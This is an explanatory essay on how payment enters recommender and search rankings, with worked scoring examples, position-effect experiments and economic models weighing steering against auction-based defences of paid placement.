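# Paid influence in recommender systems and the gap between ranking and user welfare

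## How rankings are made and where payment enters

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders items for a user. Examples include search engines, shop listings, social media feeds and AI assistants that suggest products. These systems exist because there are far more items than a user would be willing to look through. A single request on the shopping platform Shopee, for example, can involve up to 4,096 candidate products, according to *OneRank* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). The companies that decide the order often take money from the sellers and advertisers whose items they are ranking. Each advertiser wants its own item at the top, where the user wants the most suitable one.

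### From candidates to a sorted list

Most large systems gather candidates, predict how a particular user would respond to each one, combine each candidate's predictions into a score, and sort the candidates by score.

The social network X, formerly Twitter, publishes code for its "For You" feed, so the steps are easy to follow there. In the version that X (2026) released in May, the candidates are recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts by strangers that a model retrieves as a likely match for the user's history. Filters throw out duplicates, old posts and blocked authors. A second model then estimates the probability of fifteen different actions on each remaining post: that the user will like it, reply to it, linger on it, mute its author, report it and so on. The score is

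score = Σ (weight × probability of the action)

with positive weights on actions such as likes and shares, and negative weights on blocks, mutes and reports.

The model learns the probabilities from past behaviour, but the company picks the weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an independent walk-through of a later release of the code, lists 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. These numbers multiply predicted probabilities, not counts of actual likes. So a post with a 20% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply earns 0.1 from each, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a report (−0.234) is enough to wipe out both. Platforms also tend to adjust such weights frequently, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*

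The ranking objective is the quantity that engineers build the system to maximize. X's objective is a weighted sum of predicted engagement, where engagement means recorded behaviour such as clicks, viewing time, likes, replies and return visits. Shops give more weight to purchases. *The Power of Rankings* (Ursu, 2016) describes an online travel agent's algorithm that scores each hotel by how likely the customer is to click on it or book it, given the hotel's past sales, price and quality, and the customer's history.

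### A score with a price in it

Payment can enter this arithmetic as one more term. Suppose a shop has three items to rank. To a particular user, item A is worth 8, item B is worth 7 and item C is worth 5. The sellers pay the shop 0 for A, 1 for B and 4 for C. The shop computes

score = user value + w × payment

where w is a weight that the shop chooses.

| w | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Order shown |
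|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 | 5 | A, B, C |
| 0.7 | 8 | 7.7 | 7.8 | A, C, B |
| 0.8 | 8 | 7.8 | 8.2 | C, A, B |
| 2 | 8 | 9 | 13 | C, B, A |

C overtakes A when 5 + 4w exceeds 8, that is, when w exceeds 0.75. A user who takes the top item then gets 5 instead of 8, and the shop collects 4 instead of nothing. The user's loss of 3 comes all at once at that threshold. At w = 0.7, payment has already reordered the lower places, but the top item is still A, so this user loses nothing. B, the compromise between A and C, never reaches the top, because at any weight high enough for B to pass A, C is ahead of both.

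Steering means directing a user to an option because it earns the recommender more. It produces an adversarial ranking when the system's own information indicates that another option would serve the user better, as it does here for any w above 0.75.

The example assumes that the shop knows what each item is worth to the user. Real systems only have predictions, often of engagement. If people click on C most, a system that ranks by clicks will put C first even when w is zero and nobody pays. Payment for placement and ranking by engagement can therefore each make a list worse for the user without the other.

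Scores of this kind are in commercial use. The one that Tang and colleagues describe at Shopee is

s = a · p(click) · p(purchase) · price + b · p(click) · ecpm + c · relevance

Here p(purchase) is the chance that a click turns into a sale, and ecpm is a standard advertising measure of expected revenue per thousand showings. The first term rewards expected sales value, the second advertising revenue, and the third a good match with the user's search. Shopee tunes a, b and c to balance user experience against business aims. No term measures what the product is worth to the buyer, so relevance and the chance of a purchase serve as proxies. The first term also gives a higher score to the more expensive of two products that are equally likely to sell.

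### Other routes for money

In the traditional arrangement, payment doesn't change an item's score. The platform reserves certain positions, sells them by auction, and lets the recommender fill the rest. A result is sponsored if somebody paid for its position, whether or not it carries a label, and organic otherwise. According to Ursu, Expedia reserves slots at the top of the list and in the last two positions, and hotels bid a price per click for them. In the example above, C would be in a reserved slot directly above A. The user could still lose 3 points, but only by choosing the advertised item.

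Advertising can affect the order of organic posts even when the two are listed separately. X uses a separate module to place advertisements in its feed, and according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, that module can reorder organic posts after the ranking is finished so that advertisements appear next to suitable posts.

Some online shops have gone further and merged ads and organic items into one list. In *Merging Mechanisms for Ads and Organic Items in E-commerce Platforms*, An, Li and colleagues (2025) model the platform's aim as a weighted sum of revenue and user experience, with weights the platform chooses. An organic item contributes only its effect on the user, while a sponsored item also contributes its expected payment. They assume that the same product gives the user no better an experience as an ad than as an organic result, so in their model the payment has to make up any difference.

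In feeds, platforms also have to account for users leaving. *Hierarchically Constrained Adaptive Ad Exposure in Feeds* (2022) describes a trade-off in which more advertisements bring in more revenue but reduce engagement. In the model of *Efficient and Practical Approximation Algorithms for Advertising in Content Feeds* (2025), each advertisement reduces the number of further items the user will view, so the platform sometimes earns more by skipping a poorly matched one and waiting. The platform therefore also optimises the ad load, meaning the share of positions or time given to advertising, but this protects users only to the extent that annoyed users stop scrolling.

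Commissions are harder to see because they can affect rankings without an advertisement appearing. Ursu puts the commission that hotels pay online travel agents at 10% to 25% of a booking. If the site gives a better position to hotels that agree to a higher rate, the commission acts as the w × payment term in the ranking score. *Impact of OTA Bias and Consolidation on Consumers*, a critique of these companies, says that they effectively auction their top positions this way, including ones marked as "recommended". Ursu instead describes an industry in which sellers cannot directly affect their place in the organic ranking and can only bid for the reserved slots. A music service could make the same trade by giving a record label's songs a higher score in return for lower royalties per play.

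Authors can also pay to have their posts ranked higher. When Twitter published its ranking code in 2023, readers found that subscribing to Twitter Blue could double a post's score among people who did not follow the author and quadruple it among those who did. In *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm*, CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, reports that the researcher Jonathan Stray asked whether US regulators might require Twitter to label subscribers' posts as advertisements if this boost counts as paid promotion.

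With an AI assistant there may be no list at all, only a paragraph of advice. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, sort the possibilities by how deep the influence goes. Payment could get a product mentioned, or colour how the answer describes a whole category of products. It could send the user towards a particular action, or shape the user's tastes over many conversations. They define the commercial influence on a product x as

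P(x recommended, with the intervention) − P(x recommended, without it)

The definition is clear, but its second probability is for an answer the user never sees. A shopper can scroll past a sponsored kettle to the unsponsored ones, but someone who reads a slightly more favorable description of kettles has nothing to compare it with. As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented production system that auctions insertions into the generated text itself.

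### Why position is worth buying

Paid placement would not earn much if people read the whole list and picked the best item. It is hard to measure how far they fall short of that, because good items tend to be near the top already, so a raw click count combines the effect of an item's position with the appeal of the item itself.

Ursu avoided the problem by using data from an Expedia experiment. Of 166,036 hotel searches in 2012 and 2013, about a third returned the hotels in random order. In those searches, a hotel in the first five positions was about 6 percentage points more likely to get a click than one in position 21 or below. For positions 6 to 10, the advantage was 2.7 points. But position had no detectable effect on whether people booked after clicking. Around 7% of clicks led to a booking, and the estimated effect of a top-five position on that rate was about 0.01 percentage points,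 with a standard error of 0.28.

People might click near the top because they assume the better hotels are there, or because looking further takes effort. Many of Expedia's pages carried advertisements for an unnamed discount hotel at fixed positions, which pushed the hotels below them down a slot without changing their order. The displaced hotels got fewer clicks, which suggests that effort is the reason. The journal version of *The Power of Rankings* puts the average effect of one position at $1.92, less than earlier estimates that lacked random ordering. That figure may be too low for the general public, since Expedia released only searches with at least one click, and people who give up without clicking probably find searching harder.

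Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *The Ranking Effect*, found something similar on a social feed. They showed 585 American Reddit users screenshots of the site's popular-posts page, ten posts at a time, and asked them to pick one to three to read further. Different participants saw the same posts in rotated positions. A post in places 6 to 10 had roughly 40% lower odds of selection than the same post in first place. Moving up to first place therefore multiplied the odds by about 1.7, more than the 1.4 associated with participants having said beforehand that they liked the topic. Position had no significant effect on how relevant, trustworthy or well made participants thought a post was. Only 27 of the 585 named position as a reason for their choices.

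Static screenshots are a poor copy of real scrolling, and the effect was modest. First place drew 13.3% of all selections and tenth place 9.0%, compared with 10% each under an even split. Still, in two quite different settings, a high position drew attention to an item but did little for it after that. That attention is enough for a seller. The user in the worked example loses 3 points only by stopping at C, and a hotel shopper who clicks on C and dislikes it can go back to the list.

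Page layout also affects which listings get attention. When Google placed its own Flight Search box prominently among its results, clicks on paid listings rose by more than half and clicks on organic listings fell by about the same amount, according to *Design of Search Engine Services* (2013).

### From paid search to AI answers

Companies were selling search positions before Google was founded. In the 1990s, the search engine OpenText reportedly let firms buy the top spot for particular queries. There was an uproar, and OpenText did not last as a search engine. GoTo.com, launched in 1998, openly auctioned its positions.

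In 1998, Stanford doctoral students Sergey Brin and Larry Page described their prototype search engine, Google, in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, they wrote that they expected advertising to make search engines "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they doubted that a search engine paid to show phone advertisements could justify that result to its advertisers. They also noticed that a major search engine failed to return a large airline's homepage for a search on the airline's name, while the airline was paying for an advertisement on that query.

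Brin and Page worried less about the outright sale of top spots than about subtler bias. A search engine could add "a small factor" to the results of friendly companies and subtract one from competitors' results, and even experts would struggle to detect it. This factor is w in the worked example. They described a mechanism and gave a couple of anecdotes, but did not measure how common such bias was. They recommended a competitive search engine that stayed transparent and academic. Google started selling advertisements in 2000.

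Shops and travel sites followed, and Expedia's listings already included sponsored slots in Ursu's data from 2012 and 2013. Advertising beside AI answers mostly began in 2025 and 2026. Qiu and Mei document that by May 2026, Google was running advertisements around its AI Overviews, the generated summaries in its search results, and Microsoft and OpenAI were placing labelled advertisements below Copilot and ChatGPT answers. Anthropic had said that its assistant, Claude, would stay free of advertising.

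### What counts as good for the user

The worked example gave each item a tidy value to the user. In practice somebody has to decide where such numbers come from.

Behaviour is the easiest evidence of user preferences to collect. A revealed preference is inferred from what a person does, while a stated preference is what they say they want when asked. The Reddit experiment shows one weakness of revealed preferences. If first place attracts clicks by itself, a record of clicks partly reflects the old ranking, and a system that learns from it will treat some effects of its own placements as the user's taste. Stated preferences avoid this feedback loop, but people are poor at explaining their own choices, as the 558 participants who did not mention position show.

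In *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023) start from an idealised recommender whose predicted match between user and item equals the user's benefit. They reject this assumption because a real system can only estimate preferences, and because people benefit from using a service over time, as their tastes and contexts change, rather than from a single item. Commercial proxies can capture much less of that benefit. When Shopee tested its new ranking model in January 2026, it measured user experience by the share of queries with irrelevant results. That measure would not detect that item C, if relevant, was still 3 points worse than A.

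User welfare means how well off the user is, and researchers measure it in three main ways. Monetary value is the amount a person would pay to have something, or would demand to give it up. Reported well-being comes from people's answers to questions about their mood or satisfaction with life. Considered judgement is what a person concludes on reflection, such as whether an hour was well spent.

Someone who watches short videos until one in the morning might still want a fair sum the next day to delete the app, because all their friends are on it. They might also be in a worse mood than usual because they slept badly, and wish they had stopped at eleven. They can report all three honestly, because each depends on different things. The sum depends on how rich they are and on what everybody else uses. Mood doesn't reflect the value of things that are unpleasant but worth having, such as news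 of a war. Considered judgement can reflect that value, but it changes with the wording of the question, and the person may well stay up until one again that night despite their regret.

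## The case that payment turns a ranking against its users

A seller whose product would come first anyway has little reason to pay for first place, except to keep a rival out of it. The sellers with the most to gain from paying are those whose products would otherwise rank lower. A company that takes their money therefore profits from showing people something other than its best guess at what they want. Brin and Page expected this of search engines in 1998. Economists have since worked out several ways it could happen, and who loses depends heavily on the mechanism.

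### Errors, leanings and adversarial rankings

A ranking errs when it puts the wrong item first for reasons unrelated to money, such as misjudging the user's tastes. The first item is still the one best supported by the system's information.

A ranking leans towards payers when payment changes the order but the system still estimates that the top item is at least as good for the user as any other. For example, payment might break a tie or lift an item from eighth place to third. The ranking becomes adversarial when payment puts an item first that the system estimates is worse for the user than another, as happened with item C in the scoring example. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it or knowing about it. An engineer could check for it by setting all payments to zero, running the ranking again and comparing the estimated value of the new top item with that of the original,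 but outsiders can rarely do this.

The definition has a loophole. If a shop never estimates what its products are worth to buyers, there is no estimate for payment to override. On a strict reading, its ranking can then err or lean but cannot count as turned against its users, however badly they do.

### An equally good item at a higher price

Suppose the sponsored kettle is identical to the best organic one but costs $45 instead of $40. On relevance alone, the two tie and payment only breaks the tie. But the shop has both prices, so the comparison should include them. Anyone who buys the first kettle they see pays $5 more for the same product, which makes the ranking adversarial by exactly $5. It would instead be a lean if the more expensive seller offered something worth $5 to this user, such as delivery tomorrow, or if the list came from a search engine with no price data.

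Now suppose every seller adds the cost of placement to its price, so that every kettle costs $45 and the shop has no cheaper one to hide. Teh and Wright (2022) analysed a similar market, in which an intermediary considers both commissions and prices when it recommends firms. Steering raises commissions, and consumer prices rise with them. Adding competing firms raises prices further, though it would normally lower them. Consumers are better off only if searching on their own would have been difficult enough.

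Yet de Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A Model of Biased Intermediation*, describe the intermediary in an earlier version of Teh and Wright's model as unbiased in equilibrium, because all firms offer the same commission. An auditor would find no adversarial choices in such a ranking, even though its users were overpaying.

### Steering by commission

The standard model of bought advice comes from markets for financial products and health care. Inderst and Ottaviani (2011), in *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks*, consider an adviser who recommends one of two products, A or B, to a customer who can't judge them and wouldn't buy either without advice. The adviser has a private estimate, q, of the probability that A is the better match. The firms pay commissions f_A and f_B when their product sells. The adviser also places a value s on the customer getting the right product, whether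 out of conscience or for fear of fines and lost business. The adviser then recommends A whenever

q ≥ 1/2 − (f_A − f_B) / 2s

With equal commissions the threshold is one half, so the adviser recommends the product more likely to suit the customer. If A pays $40 more than B and s is $100, the threshold drops to 0.3, and the adviser will recommend A even to people who have a 70% chance of being better off with B. If s is $50, the threshold is 0.1.

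Only the difference between the two firms' commissions affects the advice. When the firms have equal production costs, they pay the same commission, and the advice is as accurate as it would be without commissions, however large the payments get. A firm with lower costs makes more on each sale and will pay more to get it. Favouring that firm somewhat is efficient, because selling the cheaper-to-make product to customers who would do about equally well with either saves resources. If the commissions are hidden and the adviser cares little about suitability, the advice favours that firm too much, but if the adviser cares a lot, it favours that firm too little. Ottaviani concludes in Kellogg Insight's *Commissions, Kickbacks, and Consumers* that "supply-side competition through commissions adds efficiency".

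This efficiency includes the firms' savings, which may not reach customers at all. In the model, each firm charges the full value of its product to the average customer who gets the recommendation. Customers who understand the adviser's incentives pay less for biased advice and so break even on average, while those who don't understand them lose. Inderst and Ottaviani (2010) find in *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* that product providers exploit such naive customers by raising both prices and commissions.

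### Longer searches

A platform can also lead users past products whose sellers pay it before letting them find the right one. Hagiu and Jullien (2007), in *Why Do Intermediaries Divert Search?*, point to supermarkets, which keep milk and bread at the back of the store so that shoppers walk past other products.

The model has one platform and two stores. Each user would get more from one store than from the other but doesn't know which, and every visit has a search cost. The platform knows which store is better for each user and chooses how often to send users there first. Suppose a user would get 8 from the better store and 2 from the other, and each visit costs 4. The user nets 4 if the platform sends them to the better store first. If it sends them to the other store first, they lose 2 there and then gain 4 at the better store, for a net of 2.

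Whether diversion is profitable depends on which store pays more and how many users give up. Suppose the right store pays the platform 1 per visit and the wrong store pays 3, and 100 potential users have search costs spread evenly between 0 and 10. If the recommendations are accurate, 80 people use the platform. Twenty of them have costs low enough that they visit both stores regardless of the recommendation, and the other 60 visit only the right one, so the platform earns 140. If it instead recommends a store at random, only people with costs up to 6 use the platform, so it loses 20 users. But half of the remaining 40 one-store shoppers now visit both, and revenue rises to 180.

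With costs spread evenly like this, the platform does best by tossing the coin when the wrong store pays more and recommending accurately when that store pays less. Accuracy becomes more valuable when many users are close to giving up, because a little diversion then drives many of them away.

The calculation assumes that users know how accurate the recommendations are and use that to decide whether to come. Hagiu and Jullien note that if users couldn't observe the accuracy, the platform could always gain by diverting a few more of them than they expected, so the recommendations would end up no better than a coin toss. They also find that diversion has a benefit that partly offsets the harm. It sends stores more customers who are lukewarm about them, which can lead the stores to cut prices.

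### A favoured seller

A seller that can count on being recommended has less need to win customers over. De Cornière and Taylor model a platform that owns one of two competing sellers and sends it some users who would do better with the other. In practice, a seller the platform doesn't own can buy the same prominence by contract. They cite press reports that Google paid $1 billion to be the default search engine across Apple's products.

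Suppose the sellers compete only on price, have no production costs, and would each charge $30 if the platform were unbiased. All users rely on the platform, and it sends one in ten of them to the favoured seller against their interests. In the model, the favoured seller then charges $32 and its rival charges $28. At those prices, 43% of users would be best off with the favoured seller, but the platform sends 53% there. The average user loses only about 17 cents, because people who reach the rival pay $2 less than before.

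Users always lose from bias in markets where a seller can best improve its offer by earning less on each customer. De Cornière and Taylor call this conflict. The opposite case, congruence, arises when a better offer also earns more per customer. For example, a free website may be able to charge advertisers more when its articles improve. If a platform sends extra readers to that site, the site's owner has more reason to invest in the articles, which benefits all the site's readers. Bias can then leave users better off overall, provided that quality is cheap enough to improve and the sellers are similar enough that sending a user to the wrong one does little harm. The case against bias is therefore strongest where sellers compete mainly on price, as they probably do in many shop and hotel listings.

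The sellers' combined profit rises with bias in both kinds of market. Even if the rival were allowed to pay the platform to stop the bias, it couldn't afford to.

### Weaker organic results

The better a search engine's organic results are, the less often users need to click on its ads. White (2008), in *Search Engines*, modelled a monopoly search engine that shows both, and found that the engine has an incentive to keep search quality below the maximum even when improving quality would cost nothing. But good organic results also attract users and make them more willing to put up with advertisers who don't offer the lowest prices, as the revised *Search Engines* (White, 2013) notes.

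Shops have a further reason to tamper with the organic list. A seller whose popular product comes first for free doesn't need to bid for an ad, but if the shop moves the product to the second page, the seller has to buy its place back. *Platform Manipulation in Online Retail Marketplace with Sponsored Advertising* models another tactic, in which a marketplace may make an inferior seller's product look more attractive, for instance with fake reviews, so that sellers bid harder against each other. The user might still see the popular product first, in a sponsored slot, and lose only whatever its seller adds to the price. But a user who believes the fake reviews could lose much more by buying the inferior product.

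It is less clear that a shop reliably earns more by weakening its organic results. In *To Sponsor or Not to Sponsor*, Arnold, Darmon and Penard (2012) found that organic links can make sellers bid either more or less aggressively for sponsored ones. A shop that takes a commission on sales also loses some of that income when customers can't find what they want. Choi and Mela (2019) studied this trade-off with data from an online marketplace. Users are at risk when the extra advertising revenue exceeds what the shop loses in commissions and visits.

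### Advertising costs in prices

In 2020 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority argued that sellers would pass higher advertising prices on to their customers. *How Do Digital Advertising Auctions Impact Product Prices?* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Wu, 2023) describes a less obvious form of this effect, in which people who never see an ad pay for it.

In one model, a monopoly platform knows exactly how much each user would pay for each seller's product. It auctions one sponsored slot per user, and the winner makes that user a personal price offer. Consumers who don't use the platform each consider a single familiar seller, and either pay its posted price or go without. The platform always matches users with the product they like most, because that product's seller can afford the highest bid. But users can also look up posted prices, so a seller can't charge them more than its posted price.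 Sellers therefore raise their posted prices, accepting the loss of some customers off the platform so they can charge more on it.

If two sellers have no production costs and consumers' valuations are spread evenly between $0 and $100, each seller would post a price of $50 without a platform. With half of all consumers on the platform, the model's equations give a price of about $59 under the auction. The price reaches about $73 if the platform instead runs the advertising itself for a fixed fee, choosing which product and price to show each user. Sellers then have little reason to cut prices, because the platform automatically adjusts its offers to beat any rival's cut. Bergemann and colleagues cite estimates that managed campaigns of this general kind account for over 80% of digital advertising, though real campaigns don't control prices so completely.

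Payment doesn't give anyone a worse match in this model. A platform user whose favourite product is worth $90 to them still gets it, but keeps about $17 of that value under a managed campaign, compared with $31 under the auction. Users who value their favourite at less than the posted price get a discount, but it lowers the price only to the most they would pay. Joining the platform never makes an individual worse off, but posted prices rise for everybody as more people join.

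The model's assumptions of perfect knowledge and fully personalised prices exaggerate what platforms can do, but the order of the three prices stays the same when sellers also face competition off the platform. By contrast, in a simpler model by Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, higher advertising costs don't necessarily raise a merchant's prices.

Prices can also go up when nobody pays for position. Garcia Pires, Mardan and Tremblay (2025), in *The paradox of platform recommendations*, model a platform that takes a percentage of sales and recommends substitute products. Seeing a second product page makes buyers more certain of what they are getting, so they are willing to pay more. In niche markets this can raise prices more than the extra competition between sellers lowers them, and the platform still profits from making the recommendations.

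### What the argument needs

The general claim that payment turns rankings against users rests on three premises: sellers' willingness to pay doesn't correlate with a product's value to users, users can't detect the bias, and leaving the platform is hard. If all three hold, a platform can take payment to rank a worse product first and still keep its users.

The first premise is plausible because a seller's bid depends on its profit per sale, which doesn't determine the user's benefit. For example, suppose one kettle costs $15 to make, sells for $40 and is worth $45 to the user, while another costs $30 to make, sells for $38 and is worth $50. The user gains $5 from the first and $12 from the second. Even if 10% of clicks on the better kettle lead to a purchase, and only 5% of clicks on the worse one do, the worse kettle's seller can pay up to $1.25 per click and the better one's only $0.80.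 Where sellers' willingness to pay does track value to the user, an auction puts the best match first and the ranking isn't adversarial. Bergemann and colleagues' model shows that users can still lose money through prices in this case.

If users could tell which items were paid placements and how much worse they were, they would skip them, and the position would be worth little to a seller. Users who know less than this are only partly protected. In *Inflated Recommendations* (2025), a profit-maximising firm recommends its product to picky customers even when some of them will find it a bad match. It can do this only until a recommended product is worth no more to picky customers, on average, than to customers who aren't picky. A customer can fully understand this policy and still not know whether a particular recommendation is a bad match.

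Users who notice the bias can make diverting them unprofitable by leaving, but only if they can switch easily and have somewhere better to go. Users who don't notice it remain exposed. A rival that earns its money from the same sellers has the same incentive to divert users. *Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) finds that this incentive is weaker for platforms that charge users for access, so a subscription service might be a better refuge. Leaving doesn't protect users from the price effect, because in Bergemann and colleagues' model people off the platform also pay the higher posted prices, without getting the better matching.

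Even when all three premises hold, payment changes the top result only if the platform gives it enough weight. In Inderst and Ottaviani's model, an adviser resists small differences in commission for fear of losing future business. A shop with a stake in completed sales has a similar reason to limit the influence of payment. Defenders of paid placement argue that this self-interest, together with well-designed auctions, is usually enough to protect users.

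## The case that auctions and self-interest keep paid placement useful

Defenders of paid placement accept that sellers bid out of self-interest, but argue that the sellers who can afford the highest bids are usually the ones that suit the user, so an auction produces good matches as a by-product. The money also pays for services that users get for free. And if a platform sells its best positions to bad sellers, people will stop clicking on its ads or stop visiting.

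### Why the best match might bid the most

The economist Phillip Nelson argued in the 1970s that advertising can be informative even when the ad contains no facts about the product. Suppose two coffee roasters each make $3 on a bag before advertising, and each must spend $10 on advertising to win a new customer. People who try the good coffee buy eight bags, and people who try the bad coffee buy one. Advertising therefore earns the good roaster $14 per new customer and loses the bad one $7, so only the good roaster advertises. A shopper can then treat expensive advertising as a signal of quality.

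The signal depends on repeat business, so it is weaker for a hotel in a city the traveller will visit once, and weaker still for a vitamin pill whose effects nobody can feel. Restaurants are more promising. Navdeep Sahni and Harikesh Nair ran a field experiment on a restaurant search platform in 13 Asian cities, randomly varying whether it disclosed that a listing was an advertisement. Disclosure alone brought the restaurants more calls. *Search Platforms* (Janssen, Jungbauer and colleagues, 2025) cites the experiment as a sign that sponsored slots give people useful information.

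Susan Athey and Glenn Ellison applied a related idea to search pages in *Position Auctions with Consumer Search* (2011). In the simplest version, each seller knows how likely it is to have what a user needs, and all sellers earn the same profit per sale. Say sellers A, B and C can satisfy 30%, 20% and 10% of users, and the profit is $10. A click is then worth $3 to A, $2 to B and $1 to C, so the auction lists them in order of usefulness. Users who understand this start at the top. About half of users will find what they need whatever the order, but users make 2.3 clicks on average going down from A, compared with 2.6 if the order were reversed.

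This argument relies heavily on sellers earning equal profits. When profits differ, the seller of the worse match can sometimes bid more, as in the earlier kettle example.

### An auction weighted by clicks

Search engines try to correct for some of this by considering more than the bid. In a quality-weighted auction, the platform gives each ad a score:

score = bid per click × predicted click rate

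The ad with the highest score wins, and its seller pays the lowest price per click that would have kept it ahead:

price per click = runner-up's score / winner's click rate

Suppose one seller bids $2 a click and 5% of the people who see its ad click on it, for a score of 0.10. A second seller bids $1, but 12% of the people who see its ad click on it, for a score of 0.12. The second seller wins and pays 0.10 / 0.12, or about $0.83 a click.

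The platform has a selfish reason to rank ads this way. The winning ad has a 12% click rate and a price of $0.83 per click, so the platform earns about 10 cents each time it shows the ad. If it ranked by bid alone and charged the winner the runner-up's bid, the first seller would win, pay $1 a click, and bring in only 5 cents per showing. Irrelevant ads waste space that the platform could have sold to an advertiser people want to hear from.

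But people click before they know what they are getting. A user's expected benefit from seeing an ad is the click rate multiplied by the average benefit of a click, and the score includes the click rate but not the benefit. Suppose the winning ad promises "kettles from $9", and most people who click find that the $9 kettle has sold out. A few find something else they like, so the average gain is 50 cents per click. People who click on the losing ad would gain $3 on average. Per thousand showings, the winner's 120 clicks give users a total of $60, and the loser's 50 clicks would have given them $150.

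The click rate also doesn't show whether the user would have reached the same seller through a free link further down. The auction compares only sellers who bid, so the best kettle may not be in it.

Google tried to bring the second factor in when it changed its ad-ranking function in 2011 to put more emphasis on how satisfied people are after they click. The change is described in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* by Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), who all worked in Google's search advertising group. A satisfaction score would probably penalise the $9 kettle ad, but it would be much less likely to penalise a seller who charges $45 for a good $40 kettle, because the buyer is still satisfied.

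### When a sponsored slot helps

Janssen and colleagues model a platform that knows something about each user's tastes, while users have to inspect products one at a time to find out how well each one suits them. The platform sells a sponsored slot at the top, orders the organic results however it likes, and takes a commission on every sale. When there are many products, the platform earns the most by putting the best match in the sponsored slot and shuffling the organic results.

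The best match is the product most likely to sell from the top slot, so putting it there makes the slot worth the most to sellers. Shuffling the rest of the list makes it less attractive, which discourages people from looking past the sponsored product. Those who do look further have to inspect more products before they find one they want.

For example, suppose the kettles in a shop are worth between 0 and 100 to a user after paying for them, with all values equally likely. Inspecting a kettle costs the user 8 in time and effort. The shop knows only whether each kettle is in the top or bottom half for this user. If the user searches as well as possible, the model gives these results:

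| What the shop shows | User's expected net benefit |
|---|---|
| Top-half kettles first, no sponsored slot | 72 |
| One top-half kettle in a sponsored slot, the rest shuffled | 68 |
| Everything shuffled, no sponsored slot | 60 |

Whether the sponsored slot helps users depends on how the shop would rank kettles without it. If the shop would otherwise rank entirely for its users' benefit, adding the slot leaves them 4 worse off. The sponsored kettle is as good as the one that would have been first, so the loss comes from the changed order of the kettles below it.

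A shop funded by commissions has less reason to rank honestly. If all kettles cost the same, it earns the same commission whichever one the user buys, so it needs to sort the list only well enough to stop people leaving. If prices differ, it ranks expensive kettles higher because they bring in a larger commission. The sponsored slot leaves the user 8 better off than a shop that shuffles everything would. It also tends to go to a cheaper product than the ones the shop would promote for the commission. A seller bidding for the slot cares about its own chance of a sale, which a high price would reduce, while the shop only needs the user to buy one of the expensive products eventually.

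These results assume that users understand how the platform ranks products and that sellers don't change their prices when they win the sponsored slot. Janssen and colleagues expect that a seller who could change its price would raise it after winning, which would reduce the user's gain. The platform's best strategy can also change when there are only a few products. In one of their examples with four products, the platform sometimes does better by putting a poor match in the sponsored slot, because this makes users more pessimistic about the rest of the list and less inclined to keep searching.

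Competition improves the organic results in this model. If the user could get a net benefit of 65 from another shop, this one would have to sort its most prominent organic results well enough to give the user 65 too. Janssen and colleagues conclude that the harm to consumers comes from platforms' market power rather than from search advertising.

Yu (2024), in *The Welfare Effects of Sponsored Product Advertising*, estimated a model from data on Amazon searches, purchases and advertising bids. In the model, consumers and sellers could both gain if Amazon dropped advertising and kept its commission unchanged, but both would lose if it then reset the commission to the level that suited it best. Whether ads pay for free or cheap services therefore depends partly on how else the platform would charge. A ban on sponsored slots would not reduce the platform's power to raise income in other ways.

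### Ads that people learn to ignore

A platform might also limit bad ads because they make people less likely to click on its other ads. Hohnhold and colleagues set out to measure this effect at Google. An ordinary test would show more ads to one group and count the clicks, but that count would combine the immediate effect of having more ads to click on with any change in people's clicking habits.

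They separated the two by adding a second stage. After one group had seen the altered ads for a few months, Google showed both groups the same ads again. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people learned in the first stage. In a second design, the researchers tracked the learning as it happened by comparing people who had seen the altered ads continuously with a new random group each day, whose habits came from Google's normal ads.

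*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) reports how ten changes to the number and ranking of ads affected people's willingness to click. Over time, that willingness rose or fell toward a new level, depending on the quality of the ads people had seen. Quality was measured by the relevance of the ad and the standard of the page it linked to. After a run of bad ads, people also clicked less on good ones, which Hohnhold and O'Brien call "ads blindness".

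The effect was strong on smartphones, so Google cut the ad load on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that both user experience and the business benefited. This is good evidence for the defenders. Google gave up advertising space it could have sold, because its own experiments indicated that the extra ads would cost it money later. The mechanism doesn't require a competitor, since people with no other search engine can still stop clicking on ads.

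However, people can only learn from what they notice. They notice a page full of junk, but a buyer who overpaid by $5 usually doesn't find out. Google was also looking for the ad load that earned the most in the long run. Users would probably choose a lower one, because ads can annoy them without changing how they click, and that annoyance doesn't affect Google's revenue.

### How much advertising people tolerate

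The music service Pandora tested whether heavier advertising drives listeners away. From June 2014 to April 2016, it randomly assigned some of its listeners to nine schedules, with three, four or six interruptions an hour and between one and two ads per interruption. A larger control group kept the normal schedule. Pandora couldn't always find an advertiser to fill a slot, so the lightest schedule delivered 2.7 ads an hour and the heaviest 5.0, compared with 3.6 in the control group. The ads didn't affect which songs came next, so the experiment tested ad load rather than ranking.

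In *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed data on almost 35 million Pandora listeners. By the final month, each additional ad per hour had reduced listening by 2.1%, mostly because people listened on fewer days or gave up Pandora, rather than because their sessions were shorter. The effect took 12 to 15 months to reach its full size, and a test lasting a month or two would have found only about a third of it. A company that relied on short tests could therefore easily play more ads than was in its own interest. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a later Pandora experiment with more than seven million users, in which listening also took more than a year to settle.

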